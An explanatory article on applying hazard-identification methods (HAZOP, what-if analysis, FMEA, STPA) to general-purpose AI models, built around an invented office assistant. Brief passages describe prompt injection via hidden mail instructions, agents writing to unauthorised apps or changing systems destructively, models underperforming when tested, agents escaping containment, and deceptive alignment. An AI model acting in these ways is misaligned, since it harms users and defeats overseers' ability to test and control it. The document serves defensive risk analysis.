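# Hazard identification methods from safety engineering and the unforeseen capabilities of AI models

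## What hazard identification is and why a general-purpose model strains it

Hazard identification is the step of a risk assessment in which people find and describe what could cause harm, before anyone estimates how likely or severe that harm would be. Chemical plants, aviation and the makers of machinery and medical devices depend on it. Engineers in those fields have developed structured methods, including the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the structured what-if technique, failure mode and effects analysis, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). These methods are meant to find hazards that nobody has yet listed, including ones that have never caused an accident. Researchers and regulators now want methods that do the same for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform a wide range of tasks that nobody specifically designed them to do.

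*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the international standard ISO 31000 and divides risk management into five stages. In planning, an organisation decides what system it is assessing and how much risk it would accept. Identification then produces a list of possible sources of harm, the events they could lead to and the consequences. Analysis estimates the likelihood and severity of each entry, evaluation compares the results with the criteria set in planning, and mitigation reduces the risks that are too high. In practice the stages overlap. A HAZOP team, for example, usually notes causes and existing safeguards while it is still looking for hazards.

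Every stage after identification works on the list that identification produced. Under the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers identify a model's systemic risks, analyse each one, decide whether the risks are acceptable, and mitigate them if they are not. A risk missing from the list is never analysed, judged or mitigated. PLC Academy's *Risk Assessment Example with ISO 12100*, a trade tutorial on machinery safety, likewise says that the later steps cannot deal with a hazard that never entered the assessment.

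Estimating known hazards more carefully does not account for the hazards a study missed. Suppose, as a simplification, that the harms from separate hazards add up, and that hazard $i$ causes harm of severity $s_i$ with probability $p_i$. The total expected harm is then $R=\sum_i p_i s_i$. A study that found only some of the hazards leaves terms out of this sum, and since no term is negative, its total is at most $R$. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report a concern from a workshop of 22 experts that many current AI risk estimates may in effect be lower bounds. A lower bound still helps with comparing two safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe enough to release.

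The list can grow after release, since under the Code developers monitor the model and take serious incidents and near misses into account. But by the time they repeat the identification step, users or attackers may already have found the hazard.

### An invented case

Suppose a company gives its staff an office assistant that runs on a general-purpose model. The assistant reads incoming mail, queries the customer database and sends messages. Before release, the company checks that its replies are accurate and that database records go only to staff with permission to see them. Some weeks later, users find that the assistant can work out where correspondents live from attachments that don't state the address, such as a photograph taken from a window or a scanned receipt. This is an unforeseen capability. Nobody at the company or the model's developer had thought of it, so nobody had tested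 for it.

What the hazard is here depends on the definition used. General risk standards define a hazard as a source of potential harm, and Ziosi and colleagues give high voltage and disease-causing organisms as examples. On that definition, the model's ability to infer addresses is a reasonable candidate, and so are the personal details scattered through the attachments. In STPA, by contrast, a hazard is a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss when particular worst-case conditions hold in the environment, as *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013), a set of slides on the method, defines it. A loss is an outcome that the people concerned regard as unacceptable, such as injury or the disclosure of private data. The STPA hazard in the office would be something like "the assistant can send a person's home address to somebody with no right to it". That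 state could last for months without harm, but it leads to a loss when the person asking turns out to be a violent former partner.

The standards define a hazard as a thing, whereas STPA defines it as a situation. This difference matters in practice because a team can write down the STPA hazard without knowing how the assistant would obtain the address.

Three further terms separate the ways a model contributes to a hazard. A capability is what the model can do, in this case infer an address. A propensity is what it tends to do, such as whether it includes the address in a draft reply unasked, gives it only on request, or declines to give it. An affordance is something the deployment gives the model access to. In the office, the affordances are the mailbox, the customer database and the power to send messages. Without the mailbox, the same capability is close to harmless, because there are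 no attachments to read. This is roughly why Jackson and colleagues insist that capabilities are sources of risk and not risks in themselves, since harm also needs people with motives, a target and a setting.

According to Ziosi and colleagues, many AI companies' safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities, such as help with weapons, and propensities, such as undermining safeguards, and treat affordances and the deployment context less systematically. They class this as a shortcoming of implementation, meaning that the field broadly agrees on what to do but does not do it. They class the problem of unknown risks as a challenge to the established frameworks themselves.

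### Four parts that the methods share

The methods follow quite different procedures, but each involves a description of the system, a way to generate questions, a team, and a record.

In a HAZOP, the description states what each part of a process should do, known as its design intent. Failure mode analysis breaks the system into elements. STPA diagrams who or what issues instructions, what they act on and what feedback they receive. For the office assistant, any of these descriptions would show the employees who instruct it, the mailbox, the database and the sending function.

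A structured method uses a set procedure to generate questions, instead of relying on people in a meeting to say what worries them. HAZOP combines short guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" with the parameters of the process. The what-if technique uses prompts about matters such as timing and amount, and failure mode analysis goes through the ways each element could fail. This leads the team to examine parts that nobody was worried about, but it generates questions only about what the description of the system contains.

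The team supplies the answers, which vary from one team to another. Guidance on machinery from the Bureau of Indian Standards makes a team leader responsible for planning, performing and documenting the work, and warns that different teams analysing similar situations will not always reach the same detailed results. The warning concerns risk estimation, but there is little reason to expect hazard identification to vary less, since it depends even more on imagination.

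The record is usually a risk register. Ziosi and colleagues want it to include the study's scope, assumptions and methods and a history of changes, as well as the risks. *A hazard missed is a hazard uncontrolled*, by the safety consultancy Risktec, adds that operators must revisit the hazards periodically because designs and conditions change. In a plant, such changes normally show up in the drawings. But if the office assistant's supplier switches to a newer model, the assistant can gain capabilities while the description of the system (mail, database, messages) stays the same.

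### The objection from missing specification

That last point leads to the main objection to using these methods on general-purpose models. Jackson and colleagues raise it about probabilistic risk assessment, which has its roots in the nuclear and aerospace industries and works by breaking an accident into smaller events and assigning a probability to each. The method assumes that people can broadly identify and specify in advance how a system might fail. This assumption works for systems with well-understood components and operating limits. But a large language model has open-ended capabilities and operates in open-ended settings, so it keeps failing in new ways that no one could readily have listed beforehand. Ziosi and colleagues make much the same objection to HAZOP, the what-if technique and failure mode analysis, which were developed around bounded, deterministic systems.

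A question-generating device has to be applied to a list of parts, steps, functions or instructions. A pump's designer can supply that list, having designed the pump to do those things. Nobody writes such a list for a general-purpose model, because its developer trains it on a vast body of data and discovers much of what it can do only afterwards. The team therefore applies the questions to an incomplete list, and the finished study doesn't reveal the gap because its register records only the questions the team considered.

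The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies maintain documents setting out how a model should behave. Such a document resembles a specification and gives a HAZOP team a rough design intent, but it does not describe what the model can do. A rule against disclosing stored addresses, for example, does not cover an address that the model deduces.

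Jackson and colleagues draw on a literature review and the workshop, and Ziosi and colleagues draw on a literature review. Both groups therefore argue from the nature of the systems and do not measure how much a HAZOP of an AI product would miss.

Developers can build up the missing list by testing the model, but somebody has to choose the tests. It helps to sort risks by whether the assessors have thought of them and whether anyone has established the facts. The case and the table's entries are invented.

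| | Somebody has established the facts | Nobody has established the facts |
|---|---|---|
| The assessors have thought of it | Known known: the assistant sometimes picks the wrong recipient, and the company has measured how often | Known unknown: hidden instructions in an incoming mail might steer the assistant, and nobody has measured how easily |
| The assessors have not thought of it | Unknown known: outside researchers have documented a weakness in the model, and nobody at the company has read their work | Unknown unknown: a harmful ability or interaction that nobody has yet noticed |

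A capability test normally turns a known unknown into a known known. It covers the top row, the things somebody thought to measure, and finds an item from the bottom row only by luck. The address inference was in the bottom row on the day of release. Reading could have found it only if researchers elsewhere had already documented the ability, which would have made it an unknown known. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists literature reviews, incident databases and studies of other models' capabilities among the ways to gather such information.

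Even the top row is less certain than it looks. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that some underperform when tested. Tests may therefore understate a model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues conclude that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model might fail, and that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low.

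One better reply to the objection than testing is that it also applies to ordinary machines, whose specifications have gaps too. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors gave a false signal as the legs unfolded. The control software registered a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. The false signal was expected, but the software requirements left it out. In another example, a car ferry system stopped because a rental firm had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device worked as intended. The address inference is a similar case, since no part of the office assistant has broken down and the harm comes from the model doing something well. The problem of the missing specification therefore existed before general-purpose models, though they make it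 much worse.

Another reply is that the model is only one part of the system under study. Nobody can list everything the model can do, but the company can list what it has connected the model to, who may give it orders and which outcomes it would regard as unacceptable. Leveson and Thomas go further and claim that STPA can reveal "unknown unknowns" early in development. They report that in comparisons with older methods it found every accident scenario the others found and many more. But they advocate the method, and their comparisons predate the general use of large language models, so the claim needs separate evidence for AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues more modestly that without a systematic method nobody can have high assurance that no significant risk has been missed. That seems right, but it doesn't show that any method is enough to provide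 that assurance.

Much then depends on what the study applies its questions to. A study that went through the model's functions could have caught the home addresses only if somebody had already listed "infers addresses from attachments" as a function. A study that started from the mailbox, the power to send messages and the loss "private data reaches the wrong person" would not have needed that entry, but its team would still have had to suspect that the model might learn a good deal from a photograph that reveals nothing to a human reader.

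## HAZOP: asking how each part could depart from its design intent

HAZOP comes from Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a major British chemical company. In 1963, a team of three spent four months examining the design for a new phenol plant, meeting on three days of each week. They began by asking what alternatives there were to the design, and later switched to asking how the plant might deviate from it. ICI's engineers called this an operability study. The method began to spread in 1974, the year of the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England. That year, H. G. Lawley published the first open paper on it, and the Institution of Chemical Engineers taught it in a one-week course that filled up at once. Trevor Kletz, ICI's former safety adviser, introduced the name HAZOP in a formal publication in 1983. An international standard, IEC 61882, now sets out the procedure.

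### The procedure

The team needs a design that will not change much during the study, so it usually works from finished drawings. A leader who knows the type of plant but did not design it runs the meetings, and a recorder fills in the worksheet. The others include a design engineer, a future operator of the plant and someone who will maintain it. Five people is a common minimum.

A HAZOP team first divides the plant into nodes, which are sections small enough to have one clear purpose, such as the pipe between two vessels. Choosing their size takes some judgment, because nobody can keep all of an overly large node in mind, and if the nodes are too small, the team writes the same trivial entries repeatedly.

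For each node, the team states the design intent, for example "carry liquid B from the tank to the reactor at 2 cubic metres an hour". A careful designer allows for foreseeable variation, so the intent is often a range, and the team looks for ways the process could leave that range.

The team then combines each of the node's parameters, such as flow, pressure, temperature, level or composition, with a set of guide words, usually seven.

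| Guide word | Meaning | Example for a pipe |
|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing of what the designer intended happens | No liquid flows |
| More | A quantity is too high | The flow is too high |
| Less | A quantity is too low | The flow is too low |
| As well as | The intended thing happens, and so does something else | The liquid carries an impurity |
| Part of | Only some of the intended thing happens | One ingredient of a mixture is missing |
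| Reverse | The opposite happens | Liquid runs back into the tank |
| Other than | Something quite different happens | The pipe carries the wrong liquid |

A combination that makes sense, such as "more" with "flow", is a deviation. The team skips combinations that make no sense, such as "reverse" with "temperature". For each deviation, it works out what could cause it, what would follow, and which safeguards the design already has. If those safeguards aren't enough, the team records an action and names the person who must carry it out.

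### One row of a worksheet

In an invented example, a reactor holds chemical A and a pipe feeds in chemical B at 2 cubic metres an hour. The two react immediately and give off 150 megajoules of heat for each cubic metre of B. A cooling jacket can remove at most 360 megajoules an hour. At the intended flow, the reaction releases 300 megajoules an hour, which the jacket can remove. The jacket reaches its limit at a flow of $360/150 = 2.4$ cubic metres an hour, only 20% above the intended flow. The row for "more flow" might look like this.

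| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deviation | More flow of B into the reactor |
| Causes | The control valve sticks open; the flow meter reads low, so the controller opens the valve further; an operator enters the wrong rate |
| Consequences | Above 2.4 cubic metres an hour heat builds up, the reaction may speed up out of control, and the vessel may burst |
| Safeguards | High-flow alarm; high-temperature alarm; relief valve |
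| Actions | Add a valve that shuts off the feed when the reactor gets too hot; the process engineer checks that the relief valve can handle a runaway reaction |

Much of HAZOP's value comes from comparing the causes of a deviation with the safeguards against it. If a meter that reads low causes high flow, a high-flow alarm that relies on the same meter will not sound. The team can notice this because the drawing shows which instrument feeds which alarm.

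### Counting the prompts

The number of prompts in a study is the number of nodes times the number of parameters times the number of guide words. With 60 nodes, 5 parameters and 7 guide words that gives

$$60 \times 5 \times 7 = 2{,}100.$$

At an average of three minutes per combination, with meaningless ones taking seconds and difficult ones half an hour, the study would take 105 hours, or 35 three-hour meetings. That is plausible, since a HAZOP of a medium-sized chemical plant, with around 1,200 pieces of equipment and piping, takes about 40 meetings.

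A HAZOP team can finish because the drawing is finite and shows every pipe. When the last row is full, the team has worked through all the prompts, but it may not have found all the hazards. Only a comparison with other evidence can show how many a HAZOP misses.

This estimate also covers only one deviation at a time. The 2,100 prompts form about 2.2 million pairs, and discussing each pair for three minutes would take about 110,000 hours. A team therefore relies on its members to notice the few combinations that matter, such as high flow during a cooling failure.

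### From pipes to software and learning systems

Engineers adapted HAZOP to software by applying the guide words to messages, data and conditions instead of flow and pressure. The guide words still work because each of these has an intended value, time and order. By the early 1990s there were versions for computer-controlled plants and for programmable electronics. Timing matters more in software than in a pipe, so lists of guide words for such systems often add "early" and "late", relative to the clock, and "before" and "after", relative to a sequence of steps.

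Robots that work close to people are a harder case for HAZOP. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, took the diagrams that software designers already draw and treated their elements as the things that can deviate. One kind of diagram lists the robot's uses and the conditions that must hold before, during and after each task. Another shows the messages and physical contacts between person and robot, and a third shows the robot's operating modes.

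One of his robots was a motorised walker that helps frail patients stand up, walk and sit down. Standing up had 9 conditions, which with 6 guide words gave 54 prompts. One condition was that the battery held enough charge to help the patient up and down again. With the guide word "no", the deviation was that the robot starts with too little charge. It would then stop halfway, and the patient could lose balance or fall. The analyst listed a hardware or software failure or an error in the specification as possible causes, and recommended working out the worst-case power consumption beforehand and relying only on the lower bound of the battery reading. With "other than", the battery has enough charge but the robot wrongly detects too little and doesn't start. This confuses the patient but harms nobody, so the analyst made no recommendation.

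Guiochet reports counts for three robots: a mobile arm for factories (PHRIENDS), the walker (MIRAS) and another factory robot (SAPHARI). For each robot, one analyst did most of the work in less than half a month, and colleagues and robotics experts then reviewed the results. The figures below are totals for the first two kinds of diagram.

| Project | Prompts considered | Prompts that gave a meaningful deviation | Share | Hazards |
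|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHRIENDS | 1,694 | 768 | 45% | 21 |
| MIRAS | 993 | 297 | 30% | 16 |
| SAPHARI | 2,520 | 152 | 6% | 28 |

The project with by far the lowest share of meaningful prompts produced the most hazards. Several prompts often lead to the same hazard, so more entries in a worksheet don't necessarily mean a better search. Each project also had a different analyst, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the robots and how much from the analysts. For the walker, the HAZOP found every hazard that an earlier workshop of a safety analyst and robotics experts had found, and added others, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. Guiochet still states that no single technique finds all hazards.

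In all these cases, people had written the software, whereas a trained neural network can also have faults that come from the examples it learned from. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by splitting the study into three levels, and tries the method on an underwater vehicle that uses its cameras to find a dock. Some of the same researchers had already used an extended HAZOP for such vehicles in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021). To set reliability targets for the learned components, they combined it with fault-tree analysis, in which engineers reason back from an accident to the failures that could combine to cause it.

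At the top level of the 2022 method, the team studies the vehicle much as it would study a plant. For example, "no action" at the link between the camera and the object detector makes the vehicle drift with the current onto an erratic path, and one safeguard is a second guidance system that uses sound. At the middle level, the nodes are steps in building the network, such as collecting data, labelling images and choosing training settings. A "wrong label" at this level leads to poor accuracy, which the team calls a latent hazard because it harms nobody until the vehicle acts on the network's output. At the lowest level, the nodes are blocks of layers inside the network.

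The guide words changed as well. "More" and "less" now refer to amounts of data, and "part of" to an incomplete structure or setting. Qi and colleagues added five new ones:

- "wrong", for a wrong setting or value
- "invalid", for data that may conflict with another component
- "incomplete", for data with something missing
- "perturbed", for data that an attacker has altered
- "incapable", for data that nobody can label

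The published case covers only the vehicle's perception, and the probabilities that link the levels are illustrative. Still, the method identified causes, such as careless labelling, that a study of the vehicle alone would have left out. This was possible because the network had a specific task, finding the dock, and each image had a right answer, so a label could be judged wrong.

### Language models and agents

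General-purpose models lack this support, and few HAZOPs of a language model or an agent have been published. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) only lists HAZOP among the strategies from other fields that could help people build systems on language models. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), by McDermid, Jia and Habli, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, explains why the method is hard to apply. The idea of a deviation works up to a point for conventional systems because their scope is narrow and engineers can say specifically what the system is deviating from. McDermid, Jia and Habli consider how this carries over to general-purpose AI an open research question.

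Recent HAZOP papers that involve language models mostly use them to carry out the study, and the system being studied is still a plant with a drawing and a design intent. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) reports that only 19% to 37% of the scenarios the models wrote were valid in meaning, and that the safeguards they proposed were heavily weighted towards procedures. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, tried careful prompting on the design of a portable water production system.

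The closest work to a HAZOP for open-ended systems is about household robots. In *ARGOS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) start from a problem with hazard analysis and risk assessment, a related method in which engineers list the risks of a fixed set of functions such as "navigate" and "lift". A robot that follows any instruction in ordinary language has no fixed set of functions, because each instruction can create a new one.

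Their program works from the instruction instead. Given "deliver hot soup while a child is playing", it picks out "child" and "delivery" and looks up their physical attributes in a table written by experts. The child may move suddenly sideways, for example, and the delivery must be kept steady. A language model then reasons about how the attributes interact, up to three factors at a time. In this example, the child darts across, the robot correctly makes an emergency stop, and the stop throws hot soup over the child. The program turned 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazard scenarios. Human judges and a language model rated its output above what the same underlying model produced with simpler prompts. These ratings compare the lists with each other, so they can't show which hazards all of the lists missed.

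This approach still needs a finite list. Chen and colleagues list the attributes of things in the world instead of the robot's functions, and the analysis will miss any attribute the experts leave out of their table, just as it would miss an omitted function. But the attributes may well be easier to list. In the office example, somebody who suspected nothing about the model could still point out that a photograph shows its surroundings.

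### The office assistant, row by row

Suppose the company's description of its assistant lists ten functions: reading a mail, opening an attachment, summarising a thread, searching the customer database, retrieving a record, drafting a reply, picking a recipient, sending a message, filing a mail and logging what it did. The team gives each function six attributes (content, amount, source, recipient, timing and permission). With the seven guide words, this makes $10 \times 6 \times 7 = 420$ prompts, or 21 hours at three minutes each. Many of the prompts produce nothing useful, but some are well worth the time.

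| Function and attribute | Guide word | Deviation | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a message: recipient | Other than | The message goes to another customer with a similar name | Show the employee the full address before sending |
| Retrieve a record: amount | More | The assistant pulls hundreds of records to answer one question | Limit the records per request |
| Read a mail: content | As well as | The mail contains hidden instructions, which the assistant follows | Require approval for any message that follows from outside mail |
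| Send a message: permission | No | The assistant sends a message that no employee has approved | Require confirmation |

Real agents fail in these ways. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists wrong details in a tool call, such as the wrong email recipient or transfer account, as the most common kind of failure in carrying out an action, and describes irreversible actions without confirmation as especially serious. It cites a 2024 test in which even the safest agent had failures with its tools 23.9% of the time. Agents have changed a good deal since, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones, but a HAZOP team would identify these types of failure early in its work.

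All 420 prompts concern functions in the description. "Works out where a correspondent lives" isn't among the ten functions, so no guide word is applied to it. If somebody had listed it as an eleventh, it would have added 42 prompts, and "recipient, other than" would have raised the possibility of the home address reaching the wrong person.

### Whether "as well as" and "other than" close the gap

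A defender of HAZOP could answer that two of the seven guide words exist to bring in behaviour that nobody specified. When the team applies "as well as" to the content of a drafted reply, it has to consider a reply that contains the intended answer and something more, such as the home address.

The guide word prompts the team to consider extra content, but the team still has to work out what that content might be. In a pipe, the possibilities are limited because an impurity has to come from somewhere, and the drawing shows what is upstream. In a language model's reply, the extra content could be almost anything. A sensible team would probably write "data about another customer", since the database is in the description, and might well stop there.

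In Guiochet's figures for the factory arm in the PHRIENDS study, the analyst applied "as well as" to conditions and messages 203 times and found a meaningful deviation 38 times (19%). "Other than" gave one in 218 of 304 attempts (72%), but the rate depended on what the guide word meant. For a condition, it meant that the robot takes something for true when it is false, or the reverse, and all 95 attempts gave a meaningful deviation. For the order of messages, it meant that the robot or the person sends an unexpected message, and only 25 of 97 attempts did. The guide words worked best where there was one definite alternative to consider. These figures are suggestive at most, because they come from one analyst and one robot, and an extra message may simply have been harmless in many cases. They do fit the worry that open-ended prompts yield little when nobody has a particular extra behaviour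 in mind.

If an employee asks the assistant "where does she live?", an address in the reply is not an addition, because it answers the question. It is a deviation only if the design intent includes a rule about what the assistant may disclose.

### The design intent of tools and permissions

That suggests a better defence, which is to look for the design intent outside the model. The company can state what the sending function is for, which records each employee may see and which actions need approval.

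An intent of this kind can be precise enough to test against. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes tests in which an agent can reach every app in its environment, and only the user's request marks which apps it may change. The testers place a cue in text that the agent will read, naming an app outside the request, and count any attempt to write to that app as a failure. Usually nothing blocks the write. A HAZOP team would describe this failure by applying the guide word "other than" to the choice of app. The permission settings allowed the write, so they could not have revealed the failure. The testers could recognise it because they had stated what the user intended.

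HAZOP becomes less effective as an agent's tools get broader. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent that could run commands on a user's machine over SSH and made unintended changes that left the computer unusable. Applying the guide word "more" to the amount of the system the agent changes would at least have raised that possibility. But the function "run commands" covers almost anything a computer can do, so a team would struggle to say what counts as a departure from it. The intent of a tool that can only send mail to colleagues fits in one line. Companies that want to use HAZOP therefore have a practical reason to give agents narrow tools.

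Even narrow tools don't keep the home address from getting out, because opening the attachment, drafting the reply and sending it are all permitted actions. The office case begins with reading, which the tests of agents and their apps never count as a failure, though that is reasonable in those tests.

The team could widen the intent of the sending function to "messages contain only information that the recipient may have". Then "permission: no" gives "the message contains information that the recipient may not have", which puts the harm on the worksheet. In the causes column, the team would probably list a record from the wrong customer, a forwarded thread and a mistaken recipient, and protect against those with permission checks on the database. Such checks do nothing about an address that the model has deduced from a photograph. Holding back any message with a private address in it, whatever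 its source, would stop the disclosure even if nobody knew that the model could deduce addresses from photographs. So HAZOP can cover the case if the team writes the intent as an outcome and chooses a safeguard that doesn't depend on its list of causes, but the procedure requires neither.

Qi and colleagues write that HAZOP assumes a problem can arise only when something deviates from the intended design. McDermid and colleagues point out that safety engineers in general long assumed that a system working as intended was safe. Makers of cars with automated functions had to drop that assumption, and they now also assess the safety of the intended function, meaning whether the car would be safe if everything in it worked as its designers intended.

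McDermid and colleagues suggest a way to combine HAZOP with model testing, which they call speculative. Testers and red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, would turn their findings into general classes of deviation, and engineers would apply these to a particular product as they do guide words. If testers had found that a model draws private facts from images, the office team could add "deduces" as an eighth guide word. That makes 60 more prompts, one for each function and attribute, and "open an attachment: content: deduces" would soon lead the team to the home address. The same word might also lead them to cases the testers never tried, such as working out from the timing of a customer's mails that she is away from home. This works only if somebody has already noticed the ability, in a test or in use, and engineers can then use HAZOP to apply the finding to every part of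 the product.

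## Structured what-if analysis and failure mode analysis

Each of the 420 HAZOP prompts for the office assistant concerned a function that somebody had listed. The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) depends less on such a list because its questions concern a whole procedure, such as answering a customer's mail from start to finish, so the team doesn't need to split the procedure into small parts first. Engineers in the chemical industry developed SWIFT as a quicker alternative to HAZOP. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) instead starts from the components.

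### Running a what-if study

The UK Ministry of Defence's *SWIFT*, a guide to the method, recommends a team of four to eight people, including a leader and a recorder. Before the meeting, the leader draws up a checklist from accident reports, standards, legislation and a breakdown of the task. The team agrees on what the procedure is for and then works through a short list of categories. The original list, for chemical plants, has ten categories, including operating errors, equipment malfunction, utility failures and emergency operations. Teams in other industries adapt the list and put the most hazardous categories first.

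Within a category, anyone, including the leader, may ask a question, which can begin with "what if", "how could" or "is it possible". The recorder writes down as many questions as the team can think of before anyone answers them, because stopping to discuss one can make people forget the question they were about to ask. The team then takes the questions one at a time, works out how the system would respond, notes the consequences and existing safeguards, and recommends an action where the safeguards look too weak. The leader turns to the checklist only when the ideas run out, since a team that relies on it early tends to stop thinking. (The guide is inconsistent about this, because it also tells the leader to circulate the checklist before the first session.) After the last category, the leader asks whether anything else comes to mind.

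The guide's sample log covers pumping fuel from a tanker to another ship. One question is what happens if the operator connects the hose to the wrong tank. The tank could overflow, the only safeguard is training, and the team recommends an independent check before pumping starts. In another entry, the pump casing fails in cold weather, and the team recommends replacing the pump if it is made of cast iron. To recommend that, somebody on the team had to know that cast-iron pumps have cracked in the cold.

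SWIFT is fast because the team doesn't go through the same deviations for every pipe. Looking at a whole system also makes it easier to see how its parts affect each other. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared SWIFT with a health-care form of FMEA at a service for patients on blood thinners, with two hours allotted to SWIFT and six to FMEA. *Beyond FMEA* (Card, Ward and Clarkson, 2012) suggests using SWIFT either alone or as a first stage, so that a team spends its time on detailed methods more efficiently. In the trade article *A new way to figure out what went wrong*, Card also says nothing indicates that FMEA's extra hours lead to better results. But he is promoting SWIFT, and the extra hours could still be useful even if no one has shown that they are.

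SWIFT is less detailed than HAZOP. The UK Ministry of Defence advises leaders to consider HAZOP for parts of a system with severe possible consequences or very complex controls, because it can reveal failures that aren't obvious at first. It also warns that a SWIFT study relies entirely on what the participants know, and that a reviewer will struggle to spot its oversights. A HAZOP reviewer can see that nobody combined "reverse" with "flow" at a certain pipe, whereas a SWIFT log lists only the questions people asked, with no grid to show which ones they missed.

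### Failure modes and their scores

In an FMEA, the analysts list the components of a system or the steps of a process. For each one, they write down the ways it could fail, what could cause each failure and what effect it would have. They usually rate each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and detection, where a high rating means that the failure is hard to notice in time. Multiplying the three ratings gives a risk priority number, and the team deals with the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

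Three invented rows for the office assistant might look like this.

| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient picker | Chooses another customer with a similar name | A private record reaches a stranger | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
| Attachment reader | Misreads an amount on a scanned invoice | The reply quotes a wrong figure | 5 | 6 | 5 | 150 |
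| Database search | Times out | The reply is late | 2 | 6 | 1 | 12 |

In the top row, severity is 9 because nobody can take back a disclosure. Occurrence is 2 because the company's tests rarely produced the mistake, and detection is 8 because a stranger who receives the record may never report it. The product is

$$9 \times 2 \times 8 = 144.$$

So the team would deal with the misread invoice before the disclosure. Many people find that odd, which is one reason the multiplication is controversial.

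The idea behind multiplying the ratings is sensible, because the product would be the expected harm if severity were a measured amount of harm, occurrence the probability of the failure, and detection the probability that nobody notices in time. But the ratings are ranks, which put failures in order without measuring how far apart they are, so a severity of 8 need not be twice as bad as a 4. If each step on the occurrence scale stands for a tenfold higher rate, going from 2 to 4 raises the rate a hundredfold but only doubles the product.

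The order of the results can therefore depend on the numbers chosen for the scale. Suppose the company relabels severity 9 as 9.5. The severity levels stay in the same order, since 9.5 is still between 8 and 10, but the disclosure now scores $9.5 \times 2 \times 8 = 152$ and overtakes the invoice at 150.

A one-point change in the lowest rating also changes the product the most. If one analyst rates the occurrence of the disclosure 3 instead of 2, its score rises from 144 to 216, whereas raising severity from 9 to 10 takes it only to 160. The score of a rare and serious failure therefore depends most on the occurrence rating, which usually has the least evidence behind it. A trivial nuisance with severity 2, occurrence 9 and detection 8 would get the disclosure's original score of 144.

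Analysts also disagree about the ratings. Potts and colleagues cite a study in which two groups applied FMEA to the same process and rated the severity of the same risks differently. In another study they cite, a team's consensus scores differed from the average of its members' individual scores.

The scores only decide what to fix first, so a rough order is enough when the numbers are as far apart as 150 and 12. A team can also deal with every failure of severity 9 or 10, whatever its overall score. The health-care study avoided multiplying by using five-point scales and a colour table that marked a rare failure with moderate effects yellow and a likely one with catastrophic effects red. Two groups using such a table can still disagree about what counts as moderate.

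### Versions for AI

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, published in September, propose what they call AI-FMEA. Their analysis covers four levels:

- technical components, such as the model or the data pipeline
- the loop in which an agent plans, acts and checks its work
- the agent's conduct, such as whether it keeps to its permissions
- networks of agents and the way people govern them

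One of their examples shows why they go beyond components. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The action is wrong, although no single component seems to have failed.

Their table lists twelve failure modes, with typical causes, warning signs and controls for each. They include unsupported claims, poisoned memory, unsafe actions, and the loss of information when agents pass summaries to each other. For unsafe actions, the causes include excessive permissions and a mistaken target, and the controls include an independent check on each action and a way to undo it. Another mode, the failure to contain an agent during an evaluation, covers events like those of summer 2026, when agents under test reached real systems.

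The table has no ratings for severity, occurrence or detection. Pan and colleagues don't explain why, but a likely reason is that an occurrence rating needs both a count of failures and a measure of use, such as hours of work or number of tool calls. They point out that public records of agent failures rarely include a measure of use. Their case studies concern self-driving test cars in California, an image classifier under attack and simulated perception errors in vehicles. None of them applies the twelve-mode table, so it remains untested on a working agent.

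Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give one example entry. The component is the training meant to make a model follow human wishes, for instance by rewarding answers that human reviewers rate highly. The failure mode is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The cause is that the training rewards outputs that trick the reviewers, and the effect is that the system takes harmful actions nobody asked for. They also rate the entry in words, following an extended version of the method called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA). Severity is catastrophic, occurrence is low but above zero, and the chance of detection is extremely low. They conclude that this extreme score justifies a large investment in further analysis and mitigation.

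The usual numerical scoring would give that conclusion only shaky support. Multiplying ratings of 10, 2 and 10 gives 200, less than the 216 for a middling failure rated 6 on every scale. Touzet and colleagues are probably right that deceptive alignment deserves the attention, but the reason is that a catastrophe matters even when it is unlikely, and the product of the ratings doesn't reflect that judgement. They also did not apply the entry to a real system.

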